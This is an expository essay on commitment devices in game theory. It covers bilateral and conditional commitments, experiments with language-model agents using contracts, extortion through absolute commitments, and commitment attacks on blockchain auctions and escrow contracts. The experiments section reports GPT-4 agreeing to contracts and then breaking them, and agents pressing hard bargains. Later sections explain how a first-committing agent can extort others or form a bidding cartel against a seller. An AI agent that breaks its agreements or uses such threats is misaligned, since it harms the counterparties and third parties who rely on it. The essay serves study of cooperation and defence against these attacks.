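Many real commitments are unconditional: a company caps its capacity, or a government rules out a tax rise. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, study what two players can achieve this way. In their model, both players first rule out some of their own actions, at the same time, and then choose from the actions they have left. This lets them reach outcomes that they could not reach otherwise. But these outcomes are "generically inefficient", which means that in almost every such game some other outcome would be better for both players. (The result assumes smooth payoffs and leaves out outcomes at the very edge of the range of actions.)

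In any equilibrium of this model, at least one player, J, is making its best response to the action of the other player, I. Near that best response, player J's payoff barely changes, so player J could shift its action slightly and lose almost nothing. The shift would usually give player I a real gain, and player I could return part of it through a small shift of its own. Both would be better off, but neither can make its shift conditional on the other's.

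Bade and colleagues apply their model to countries that compete for mobile capital by cutting taxes. For example, suppose each country gets *x*(2 + *y*) − 1.5*x*² points, where *x* is its own tax rate and *y* is the other country's, both in units of 10%. Without commitments, each country sets a rate of 10% and gets 1.5 points. They would get 2 points each at 20%, but then each would want to undercut the other. The best they can do by ruling out tax rates is for one country to commit to about 11.4%, to which the other responds with about 10.5%. They then get 1.52 and 1.65 points, so both gain much less than the 0.5 points they would each gain at 20%, and the country that commits first gains less than the other. Bade and colleagues prove that letting the countries commit in this way over several small steps leads to exactly the same set of outcomes.

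The theorem requires a continuous range of actions, so it does not strictly cover the prisoner's dilemma. But ruling out defection does not help agents cooperate there at all, because the other agent can exploit the one that does so.

Binding promises of payment have a similar limit. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such promises will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player makes them on its own (cited in *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. Cooperating is then the best choice for both. But if A expects this promise from B, A can do better by instead promising to pay 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects, and 2.2 if both cooperate. B's best choice is then to cooperate whatever A does, so A defects and gets 3.9, while B gets 1.1.

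In theory, players can reach a better outcome by committing to payments in small steps. In the protocol of *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players add tiny binding payments each round until the better outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. If a player deviates along the way, the others stop adding payments and play an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than the outcome they were building towards. Each player's next payment therefore depends on what the others have done so far, which provides much of what a conditional commitment would.

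### Private information

So far both agents have known each other's payoffs. When they don't, they can fail to agree even on a deal that would suit both, and being able to prove the facts may not be enough to prevent this. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the brink of war. The numbers here are added to their example. The disputed territory is worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that Country 2's army is strong, and it can make only one offer.

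A weak country 2 would accept 0.3 of the territory, while a strong one would reject anything below 0.7. If country 1 offers 0.3, it gets 0.55 on average, counting the chance of war. If it offers 0.7, it keeps only 0.3. So it makes the low offer, and war breaks out whenever country 2 is strong.

Country 2 could let inspectors in to see its strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and country 1 would then attack that site. Even a strong country 2 would gain nothing by admitting them, since country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.7, which is what war is worth to country 2. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war.

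Country 2 can solve the problem with a conditional commitment that binds it to reveal its secrets only if country 1's device rules out an attack on the weak point and accepts an agreed division. Suppose the division gives 0.75 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. A strong country 2 then gets 0.05 more than it would from war, and country 1 gets 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it would expect from war.

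DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. Every feasible payoff that is individually rational, given what each player knows about itself, can be reached in equilibrium, including all the efficient ones. Without conditional disclosure, the players would need an arrangement under which nobody gains by lying about their private information, and in some settings no such arrangement is efficient. One-sided deals also remain possible, because a player's payoff only has to be at least as good as the worst the others can inflict on it.

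This is harder to do in practice. An agent that shows its code to prove its commitment may also reveal its secrets. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough for this, and they present it as an ideal to work towards.

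### Experiments with language-model agents

The theorems concern agents that reason perfectly. In *FRP-38*, an early test with real AI models, the blockchain research organisation Flashbots gave Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 binding contracts to use in several games. The models cooperated more, especially in the simpler games. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 several times proposed or agreed to contracts against picking nearby apples even where apples were plentiful, then picked them and incurred the penalty.

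Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of getting models to cooperate in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, using six agents that ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates, the agents averaged 0.07 with no help. They averaged 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly and 0.70 when they could delegate to a mediator, whose published plan depends on who else delegates. Contracts worked best, at 0.80. Each agent proposed a contract that set payments for particular actions, and the agents then voted on the proposals. In a simulated population that shifted towards the most successful models, cooperation under contracts became almost complete.

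The agents shared those gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Some agents did better at others' expense, but the averages don't show how much of this came from hard bargaining and how much from partners' mistakes.

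Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents negotiate their own contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a 4 × 4 board of mostly red and blue squares. A player must spend a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. On 20 of the 80 boards both players can finish alone, on 20 neither can, and on 40 only the red player can. Players may promise to spend chips on each other's moves, but without a contract they can break these promises, and they broke 32% of them on average.

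Before play, the agents could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- **Tile contracts** list the squares that each player will pay for, and a program makes the payments.
- **Natural-language contracts** cover the same kind of agreement, but another language model reads the negotiation and decides which moves it covers.
- **Points contracts** commit a player to give the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal.

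Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models, pairing each model only with a copy of itself. All six are well behind today's best models.

| | No contract | Tiles | Natural language | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Games in which both players finished | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |

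Only the tile contracts clearly helped. On boards where just one player could finish alone, they raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares, but they seem to have made the agents complacent. Agents often turned down further trades, saying they already had a contract, even when it didn't cover all the chips they needed.

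The agents used their bargaining power, mainly in the points contracts. On the unequal boards, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one player (74% for the Qwen models). When the stronger player presented an offer as final, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Some agents warned their partner that it would score nothing without them. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. The negotiations were less lopsided when the agents traded squares instead of points, perhaps because the models found it harder to work out which squares would favour them.

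None of this was extortion in the sense used here. The stronger player could refuse to help, but it couldn't commit to harming a partner that rejected its offer. Its final offers weren't true ultimatums either, because it could still improve them on the next turn.

The rules of both 2026 experiments explain much of this restraint. A contract took effect only if the agents agreed to it; otherwise they played the ordinary game. An agent that refused a contract could therefore still get whatever it would have got without one, whereas the devices in the folk theorem can be used to punish an agent that never agreed to anything. Requiring both agents' consent keeps most of the benefit of conditional commitments and removes the threats, as long as neither agent can commit itself in some other way.

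## How the first agent to commit can extort the others

Suppose agent 2 has a coin and can keep it or hand it to agent 1. If agent 2 keeps it, agent 1 can either do nothing or destroy them both. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) uses this game to show what happens when an agent can bind itself without anyone else's consent.

| Agent 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
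| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hands over the coin | has no move | 1 | 0 |
| keeps the coin | does nothing | 0 | 1 |
| keeps the coin | destroys both | −∞ | −∞ |

If neither agent can commit, agent 2 keeps the coin, because agent 1 would not destroy itself over a coin. But if agent 1 binds itself to destroy both agents unless it gets the coin, and agent 2 sees this before deciding, agent 2 hands over the coin. Agent 1 has extorted agent 2, which is worse off than if neither could commit.

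The payoffs add up to 1 with or without the threat, and both outcomes are Pareto efficient, which means that no other outcome would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that this efficiency is not specific to the coin game. If some outcome is better for one player than the result of a set of best commitments, and no worse for anyone else, the players can reach it too, by keeping all the same threats and changing only what they promise. Because extortion need not waste anything, measuring total welfare or counting the threats that agents carry out can fail to detect it. One also has to look at how the payoffs are divided.

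### Commitments as cuts in a game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a commitment as a cut in a game tree. Each branching point in the tree belongs to a player, who picks a branch there, and each end of the tree has a payoff for every player. A player commits by removing some of its own branches. It must leave at least one branch at each of its branching points, and if it can't tell two points apart during play, it must make the same cut at both. An agent could bind itself to infinitely many programs, but other players care only about which moves a program still allows, so the model needs only finitely many cuts to represent them.

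In the coin game, agent 1 cuts the branch on which it does nothing. Agent 2 then has to choose between 0 and −∞.

A player that can commit gets an extra move at the start of the game to choose one of its possible cuts. Backward induction then solves the enlarged tree. With one such move, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a dominant firm that fixes its strategy before its rival responds. If two players can commit, the first to move can make its cuts depend on the other's. The solution is then a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces how it will respond to each strategy the follower might adopt. Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment absolute if it is irrevocable and can depend on others' commitments in this way.

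One example is the letter that each new British prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, with orders for what to do if a strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation is an ordinary commitment. But suppose an enemy has already bound its own submarines to attack if the letter orders retaliation, and has spies who will read it. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain with no deterrent. If Britain had committed first, it could have bound itself to renounce retaliation if its enemies also renounced it, and to attack them otherwise.

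### Which outcomes the first agent can force

When two agents can commit and every move is visible, a short algorithm finds every outcome that the first to commit can force. Call this agent the leader, or agent 1, and the other the follower, or agent 2. The algorithm relies on one operation. For two sets of outcomes A and B,

$$\text{threaten}(A, B) = \{x \in A : y_2 < x_2 \text{ for some } y \in B\},$$

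where the subscript 2 marks the follower's payoff. These are the outcomes in A that the follower would accept to avoid something in B.

The algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree and makes a list of forceable outcomes at each point:

- **At an end of the tree**, the list contains only that outcome.
- **Where the follower moves**, an outcome from one branch stays on the list if the other branch's list has something worse for the follower.
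- **Where the leader moves**, it can pick either branch, so both lists stay. The leader can also add any other outcome further down, as long as one of the lists has something worse for the follower. It demands that the follower bind itself to the added outcome, and threatens the worse one.

At the start of the game, the leader picks its favourite outcome from the final list.

In the coin game with agent 1 as leader, the algorithm starts at the point where agent 2 has kept the coin. Agent 1 moves there, so it can force either peace or destruction, and the algorithm lists both outcomes. The algorithm then goes back to the start of the game, where agent 2 chooses whether to hand over the coin. Handing it over is a possible outcome because agent 1 can threaten destruction, which is worse for agent 2. Keeping it in peace remains on the list because agent 2 prefers that to handing it over. Destruction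 is removed because it is the worst outcome for agent 2, which would hand over the coin to avoid it. Agent 1 can force either of the two remaining outcomes, and it chooses the one where it gets the coin.

If agent 2 commits first instead, it can bind itself to keep the coin whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 then gains nothing by binding itself to destroy both, so it doesn't, and the agent that committed first again ends up with the coin.

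Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make absolute commitments, in any order. The coin game is not resilient. They also compare two escrow contracts with the same purpose and find that only one is resilient, so small differences in the rules can matter.

A threat can hurt someone other than its target. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) illustrates this with popsicle vendors along a boardwalk, who stand for the operators that take turns adding trades to a blockchain. A popsicle is worth 1 to a customer, who loses a tenth of the benefit by walking on to the next vendor. Without commitments, the first vendor can charge only 0.10, because at any higher price the customer would walk on to a cheaper one. But the first vendor can bind itself to give its popsicles away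 if any other vendor charges less than 1. The others then earn nothing by undercutting, so they keep their prices at 1 or more, and the customer pays the first vendor 1, which is 0.90 more than before. The other vendors are the targets of the threat, but they lose nothing because they weren't going to sell anything anyway.

### When every player commits in turn

In Harrenstein and colleagues' broader sense, an "extortion" is a set of commitments, one for each player, made in a fixed order. Each commitment is the best that player can make, given the earlier ones and how later players will respond. It combines one promise about what the player will do if the others act as it wants with threats for every other case.

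An extortion in this sense can benefit both players. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose A commits first and binds itself to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect otherwise. B then cooperates, and both get 3 instead of 1. A has no better commitment of this kind, so this is technically an extortion, even though B gains too. The formal concept is used to predict which commitments players will make, whether or not those commitments hurt anyone.

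Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in two-player games with conditional commitments, committing first is never worse than committing second. This isn't true when players can only commit to a fixed move. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to a fixed move first always loses, but one who first commits to playing whatever beats the other's move always wins.

With three players, it can be better to commit later. In one example, two allies have identical interests, but only one of them can hurt the third player. If the harmless ally commits first and the third player next, the third player can hold the allies to a payoff of 1 each. If the ally who can do harm commits first and the harmless one last, the allies get 2 each.

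Players can do more if they can respond to each other's commitments as well as their actions. In another example, Row chooses up or down, Column can punish Row for choosing down, and a third player, Matrix, commits before either of them.

| Row | What the others do | Row gets | Column gets | Matrix gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down | Column doesn't punish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| down | Column punishes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
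| up | Matrix favours Column | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| up | Matrix favours Row | 4 | at most 1 | at most 1 |

Matrix wants Row to choose down. If Matrix binds itself to favour Column after up, Column threatens to punish down, and Row chooses up. If Matrix binds itself to favour Row after up, Row chooses up to get 4. Matrix therefore never gets 2 as long as it can respond only to actions. But it can get 2 if it binds itself to favour Row after up only when Column has committed to punishing down. Making that threat would then leave Column with at most 1, so Column doesn't threaten, and Row chooses down.

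Matrix could also get 2 by committing to choose its move by a fair coin flip if Row goes up. Row would then average 2.5 from going up, which is less than the 3 it gets from down. A random commitment is harder to verify, because one flip doesn't reveal the odds. Harrenstein and colleagues suggest that an independent party could do the randomising.

### Threatening the threatener

Matrix was able to stop someone else's threat with a commitment because it committed first. A three-player game from Landis and Schwartzbach shows how much the order matters. Agent A decides whether B or C will choose the outcome. The names and numbers below are not from the original game, but each agent ranks the outcomes as it does there.

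| Who chooses | Outcome | A gets | B gets | C gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | fair split | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | tribute | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | mild penalty | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | harsh penalty | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without commitments, B would choose the fair split and C would choose the harsh penalty, so A lets B choose. No agent can improve its result by being the only one to commit.

When A commits first and B second, A binds itself to let C choose unless B commits to the tribute. B knows that C would pick the harsh penalty, which would leave B with 0, so B commits to the tribute and gets 1. Compared with the fair split, A gains 1, B loses 2 and C loses 3.

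C can prevent this by committing, before A does, to choose the mild penalty if A makes that threat. B would then get 2 by refusing and only 1 by paying, so it would refuse, and A would end up with 1 instead of 2. A foresees this and doesn't make the threat, so C never has to choose the mild penalty, which it likes less than the harsh one.

If C can commit only after A and B, it can't help. Suppose B has refused and A's commitment leaves C to choose the penalty. C would lose 1 point by choosing the mild penalty and gain nothing, so it picks the harsh one. B knows this in advance, so it hands over the tribute.

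Landis and Schwartzbach prove a general version of this. If some agents' commitments change a game's equilibrium, letting one more agent commit after all of them can't make the game resilient again. An agent that wants to protect others from a threat has to commit before the agent making the threat does.

### Why an agent can't foresee every threat

For two agents with visible moves, the algorithm above takes time at most proportional to the number of points in the tree times the number of outcomes. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also give a version that allows any number of additional agents who can't commit. The problem soon becomes much harder with hidden moves or more commitments.

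At each yes-or-no decision, an agent can rule out yes, rule out no, or keep both, so an agent with 20 such decisions has about 3.5 billion possible cuts. If another agent commits earlier and can respond differently to each cut, the number of its possible commitments has more than a billion digits, even if it has only one yes-or-no decision of its own.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that finding the equilibrium is NP-complete with three players, hidden moves and one commitment, which means that no known method is always fast. Their proof turns a logical circuit into a game in which the committing player gains only if some combination of inputs makes the circuit output "true". If the number of commitments is unlimited, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder still, even when all moves are visible. They conjecture that it is NP-complete for three commitments with visible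 moves. Landis and Schwartzbach show that deciding whether a game is resilient is also hard in general.

These are worst cases, and many real dealings may be simple enough to check. Finding the best commitment is just as hard for the threatener, but it needs only one that works, and in the game with a single commitment, anyone can quickly check whether a proposed one does. The defender has to rule out every commitment that might work. An agent that can't do this could limit itself to dealings that are easy to check, such as a sale between two parties with visible moves, or adopt a general policy for refusing threats.

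### Being predictable is a form of commitment

If Row can run a copy of Column's program and see its move in advance, Column has in effect committed first. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other, and shows that this can build trust. In its main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her $100,000, and each side gains $25,000 if the AI is honest. But the company could instruct the AI to steal everything, so without simulation Alice refuses. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, in one equilibrium she does so five times out of six and the AI is honest 93% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000.

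In other games, simulation hurts the player who uses it. Row is the simulator here:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better by playing left whatever Row does, so without simulation Row plays down and gets 2. If Column knows that Row will simulate it, Column can play right, and Row's best response is up. Row then gets 1 and Column gets 2. Row would be better off if it couldn't simulate Column, even if simulation used no resources. Similarly, in the game of chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve. If one driver is certain to simulate the other, the simulated driver goes straight and the simulator swerves.

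Simulation can also make both players worse off. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a project, but the first has to protect the money with a password. If the second could learn the password by simulating the first, the first would refuse to start the project.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best response to what it sees, so none of these losses involves a threat by the simulator. But simulation can expose the simulator to threats. In the coin game, agent 1 can write a program that binds it to destroy both. The threat works if agent 1 knows that agent 2 will read the program. If agent 2 can't read it, agent 1 gains nothing by binding itself, and agent 2 keeps its coin.

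The prospect of such losses can discourage an agent from simulating another at all. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) suppose that simulation reveals only how likely each move is. Alice can gain $20,000 by trusting a robot but will lose $100,000 if it steals, and simulating it costs $2,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she'll trust any robot that is honest more than five times in six. The robot's owner therefore makes it honest only slightly more often than that. Alice can't expect to earn back her $2,000, so she neither simulates the robot nor trusts it.

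They prove that this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before acting. The simulated agent can respond harshly to every move except the one it wants, which limits the simulator to what it could have guaranteed itself without simulating. The simulator then has no reason to pay for simulation. Simulation can still help if Alice can choose to trust the robot with less money without the robot knowing. The robot's owner then has to make it honest about 88% of the time to win her full trust, which leaves Alice enough profit to cover the cost of simulating the robot.

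### When the assumptions fail

In the coin game, agent 1 is certain that agent 2 will see the threat, understand it and give in. If it had any doubt, it would do better not to threaten, because it would be risking an infinite loss for a coin. Uncertainty doesn't always deter threats that would do the threatener little harm, and it makes them more destructive because the threatener sometimes has to carry them out. In the purchasing example, A gains $5,000 if B gives in and loses $2,000 if it has to buy up the part. Suppose A doesn't know whether B depends on that part or has another supplier and would refuse. A gains on average by making the threat if the chance that B depends on the part is more than 2 in 7, or about 29%. If the chance is 30%, A makes the threat and has to carry it out 70% of the time.

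Agents also may not see all of each other's commitments. The real submarine letters are secret, so an enemy would find it hard to make its own orders depend on their contents. Open-source game theory usually studies programs that can read each other's exact code, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends it to partial transparency. But a threatener doesn't always need everyone to know about the threat. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) finds that one such attack can work even if many of the bidders are unaware of it.

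In the models, binding oneself is also free. Landis and Schwartzbach ignore the fees for running a smart contract, which is reasonable when the stakes are much larger. If binding costs $50, a threat to extract less than that loses money, though a threatener that can reuse one contract against many targets can spread the cost. Technical limits may matter more than fees. In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach judged the popsicle attack infeasible at the time, partly because most blockchains supported too few kinds of instruction.

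Every result so far depends on a fixed order of commitments that all the agents know. Suppose instead that each agent in the coin game commits before seeing what the other has done. Agent 1 commits to destroying both agents unless it gets the coin, and agent 2 commits to keeping the coin. Agent 2 then keeps the coin, and agent 1's commitment destroys them both. The ability to commit can therefore be disastrous when the order is unclear, even though it wastes nothing when the order is clear. Each agent also has a reason to commit before the other does.

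Finally, the coin game is played only once. If agents meet again, giving in can invite further demands. Say B can pay $5,000 each time or refuse once and suffer the $20,000 shortage. If paying would lead to at least four more demands, while a single refusal would end them, B does better to refuse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a state that won't negotiate with terrorists, which may mean that some people die now but more are saved later. A reputation for refusing only works if agents can recognise each other when they meet again, which unique identifiers would make easier. Threateners also have to learn of the reputation before they commit, because an agent that has already bound itself will carry out its threat whatever it then learns about the target.

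## Committed threats in auctions and escrow sales

Suppose three agents are bidding for two identical items, such as two hours of computing time. Each agent wants one item, which is worth $6 to the first, $8 to the second and $10 to the third, and all three know these values. The two highest bidders win and pay their own bids, and a random draw settles ties. Without commitments, the $8 and $10 buyers only have to bid slightly more than $6, because the $6 buyer won't bid more than that. They gain about $2 and $4, the $6 buyer gains nothing, and the seller gets about $12.

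Landis and Schwartzbach show how a buyer that can commit first can eliminate almost all of the seller's revenue. Suppose the $10 buyer commits first. It deploys a program that bids two cents if both other buyers commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise bids just over $6, as it would have done anyway. If they do, the $10 buyer wins an item for two cents. The other two tie for the second item, and a draw decides which of them gets it for one cent.

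Both have good reason to go along. The $6 buyer gets an even chance of an item worth $6, or $3 on average, instead of nothing. The $8 buyer gets $4 on average instead of $2. With these values, any of the three buyers could lead the attack (the table ignores the cents):

| | No commitments | $10 buyer leads | $8 buyer leads | $6 buyer leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 buyer gains | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
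| $8 buyer gains | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| $10 buyer gains | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Seller gets | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

The total falls because the items no longer always go to the two buyers who value them most. The attack also works if the winners pay the highest losing bid instead of their own. Sealing the bids doesn't prevent the attack, because the buyers' programs respond to each other's commitments and don't need access to any bids.

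### Who is coerced

When the $10 buyer leads, it coerces nobody, because a buyer that refuses faces the ordinary auction. All three buyers do better by accepting. The seller loses $12, but no one has threatened it or asked it for anything. The buyers have formed a cartel. Bidding cartels are normally fragile, since once the others have agreed to bid a cent or two, the $6 buyer could bid three cents and be sure of an item. Here the $6 buyer can't cheat because its program has already fixed its bid. The buyers are cooperating through conditional commitments, much as in the prisoner's dilemma, at the expense of the seller, who is outside the agreement.

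The $6 buyer has to make a real threat, because the others wouldn't mind going back to an auction that the $6 buyer loses. It binds itself to bid just over $8 if either of them refuses. The $8 buyer would then win nothing, the $10 buyer would have to pay about $8, and the $6 buyer would pay about $8 for something worth $6 to it. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, an earlier version of this work, stress that the threat is credible even though the $6 buyer would lose money by carrying it out.

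With these values, even that threat leaves its targets better off than they would be without commitments. But if the lowest value is $3 instead of $6, the ordinary price drops to about $3, and the other two buyers would normally gain $5 and $7. The $3 buyer now threatens to bid just over $8. The others would get $0 and $2 if they refused, and $4 and $5 on average if they accepted. They accept, but this is extortion, because they end up $1 and $2 worse off than if nobody could commit. The extorter gains $3, the seller loses $6, and the combined total for the buyers and seller falls from $18 to $12.

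Landis and Schwartzbach measure the attack's effect by comparing the buyers' combined gains with and without it, which leaves out the seller. By this measure, the attack looks very good in the original example, where the buyers' gains rise from $6 to $17. They suggest that blockchains, which auction off the space for transactions, might do better to use lotteries when users' values are similar. They also warn that such auctions could stop being worth running if the attack became widespread.

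### When the attack fails

Suppose there are *n* buyers and *m* items. The leader promises items outright to *k* buyers, including itself, and the rest draw lots for what is left. Let *L* be the highest value among the buyers who would lose the ordinary auction, which makes it the ordinary price too. A buyer with value *v* in the lottery gets *v* − *L* by refusing, if it would have won an item, and *v*(*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) on average by accepting. It therefore accepts if

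$$\frac{v}{L} < \frac{n-k}{n-m}.$$

The attack works if this holds for the highest value in the lottery. With three buyers, two items and *k* = 1, the right-hand side is 2, so that value has to be less than twice the ordinary price. With values of $3, $8 and $10, the $10 buyer can't lead, because the $8 buyer would gain $5 by refusing and only $4 by accepting. (The $3 buyer can lead because it threatens something worse than the ordinary auction.)

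A leader can deal with a few buyers who have very high values, or who ignore the scheme, by counting them among the *k* who are guaranteed an item. Competition for the items makes the attack harder. If there are 100 buyers and *k* = 1, the highest value in the lottery can be up to 4.95 times the ordinary price with 80 items but only 1.98 times with 50.

Landis and Schwartzbach calculate that in large auctions the condition almost certainly holds if values are spread evenly from zero upwards and buyers outnumber items by less than 53%. The margin looks very thin, though. If 100 buyers value the items at exactly $1, $2 and so on up to $100, and there are 80 items, the condition narrowly fails for every *k*. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on small irregularities in the values. The attack is more reliable when values cluster well above zero, as they might if every buyer could get something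 similar elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that buyers care only about their average gain. An agent told to secure an item at any reasonable price might prefer a sure gain of $2 to a 50% chance of gaining $8.

Buyers can block the attack by binding themselves to refuse, as Landis and Schwartzbach point out, but only if enough of them do so before the attacker commits. In the extortion example, the $10 buyer could do this alone. If it has already bound itself to bid as usual, carrying out the threat would make the $3 buyer pay $8 for an item worth $3 to it.

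The seller can protect itself with a reserve price. With the original values and a reserve of $5, accepting gives the $8 buyer an even chance of gaining $3. That is worth $1.50 on average, less than the $2 it gets by refusing, so the $10 buyer can't lead. The $8 buyer can't lead either. The $6 buyer still can, but it gains only $1, and the seller still gets $10.

### An escrow that lets the seller force a dispute

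In an escrow sale, the danger is that one side will fail to deliver or pay. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, propose a smart contract for selling digital goods without an intermediary. Suppose a file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60, and each side puts down a deposit of $30. The sale goes as follows:

1. The seller publishes a hash of the file and pays its deposit into the contract.
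2. The buyer pays in the price and its own deposit.
3. The seller sends the buyer a file.
4. The buyer accepts it, which releases the price to the seller and returns both deposits, or disputes it.
5. In a dispute, the contract hashes the file. If the hash matches, the seller gets the price and the buyer loses its deposit. If it doesn't match, the buyer gets all its money back and the seller loses its deposit.

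A lost deposit goes to neither side. In a slightly simplified version of the game, the payoffs in dollars are:

| Seller sends | Buyer | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the right file | accepts | 40 | 60 |
| the right file | disputes | 10 | 60 |
| a wrong file | accepts | −60 | 60 |
| a wrong file | disputes | 0 | −30 |

Without commitments, this works as intended. The buyer accepts the right file and disputes a wrong one, so the seller sends the right one.

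Landis and Schwartzbach show that a seller who commits first can make the deal worse for the buyer. The seller commits to sending the right file only if the buyer has committed to disputing that file, and to sending a wrong file otherwise. If the buyer refuses, it gets a wrong file, disputes it and ends up with $0. Complying leaves it with $10, because it gets the right file but loses its deposit by disputing it. The buyer therefore complies, and gains $10 instead of the $40 it would have gained without the threat. The seller gets $60 in both cases.

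This works only if three things are true. The buyer must be able to commit too, because otherwise it would accept the right file once it arrived. The deposit must be less than the $40 that the buyer expects to gain. And the seller must choose to hurt the buyer when it has nothing to gain. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that it does, which is a strong assumption about an ordinary seller but might suit an agent working for the buyer's competitor.

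A larger deposit may not solve the problem, because in the full version of the contract the seller can also send garbage that nobody can decrypt. If the buyer contests it, the contract destroys both deposits and the payment, and the buyer loses $90. Landis and Schwartzbach therefore conclude that the seller can force a false dispute whatever the size of the deposit. This assumes that the buyer contests the garbage. If it could accept the garbage and lose only its $60, the threat would fail for deposits above $100.

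### Why an arbiter who makes mistakes helps

A smart contract can't use a hash to verify the delivery of a physical good or a service, such as a book or a roof repair. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, proposes an escrow for such sales that relies on an outside arbiter. The buyer pays the price into the contract and the seller delivers. To dispute the delivery, the buyer must bet a fixed sum that it will win. The seller can then give up, which returns the buyer's money, or bet the same sum. If the seller bets, the arbiter decides. The winner gets its bet back and the price, and the loser's bet pays for the arbiter's time.

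Suppose the arbiter is wrong 10% of the time, the price is still $60 and the bet is $30. A seller that has delivered gets $60 if the buyer accepts. If the buyer falsely disputes the delivery, the seller gets 0.9 × $60 − 0.1 × $30, or $51 on average. The seller doesn't force a false dispute because it would lose $9 on average by doing so. The hash-based contract lacks this safeguard because an honest seller always passes the hash check.

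The arbiter's mistakes therefore protect the buyer. With a perfect arbiter, the seller would get $60 with or without a dispute, so a spiteful seller could again force one.

Landis and Schwartzbach give a second reason why this contract resists the threat. By their figures, the buyer would rather go without the goods than make a false dispute. But they count the delivered goods as worthless to a buyer that loses the dispute. If the buyer keeps the goods and they are still worth $100, it averages $100 − 0.9 × $90, or $19, by complying, so it might well give in, although the first reason is enough for the contract to resist the threat.

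The size of the bet matters in both directions. If *x* is the price and *γ* is how often the arbiter is wrong, Schwartzbach shows that the bet *λ* must satisfy

$$x\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} < \lambda < x\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

No bet satisfies this unless the arbiter is right more than half the time. With a price of $60 and an error rate of 10%, the bet must be between about $7 and $540. If it is too small, a seller that delivered nothing may fight a dispute in the hope of a mistaken ruling. If it is too large, the seller can deliver nothing and commit to fighting any dispute. With a bet of $600, disputing would cost the buyer $66 on average, so the buyer would do better to accept and lose $60.

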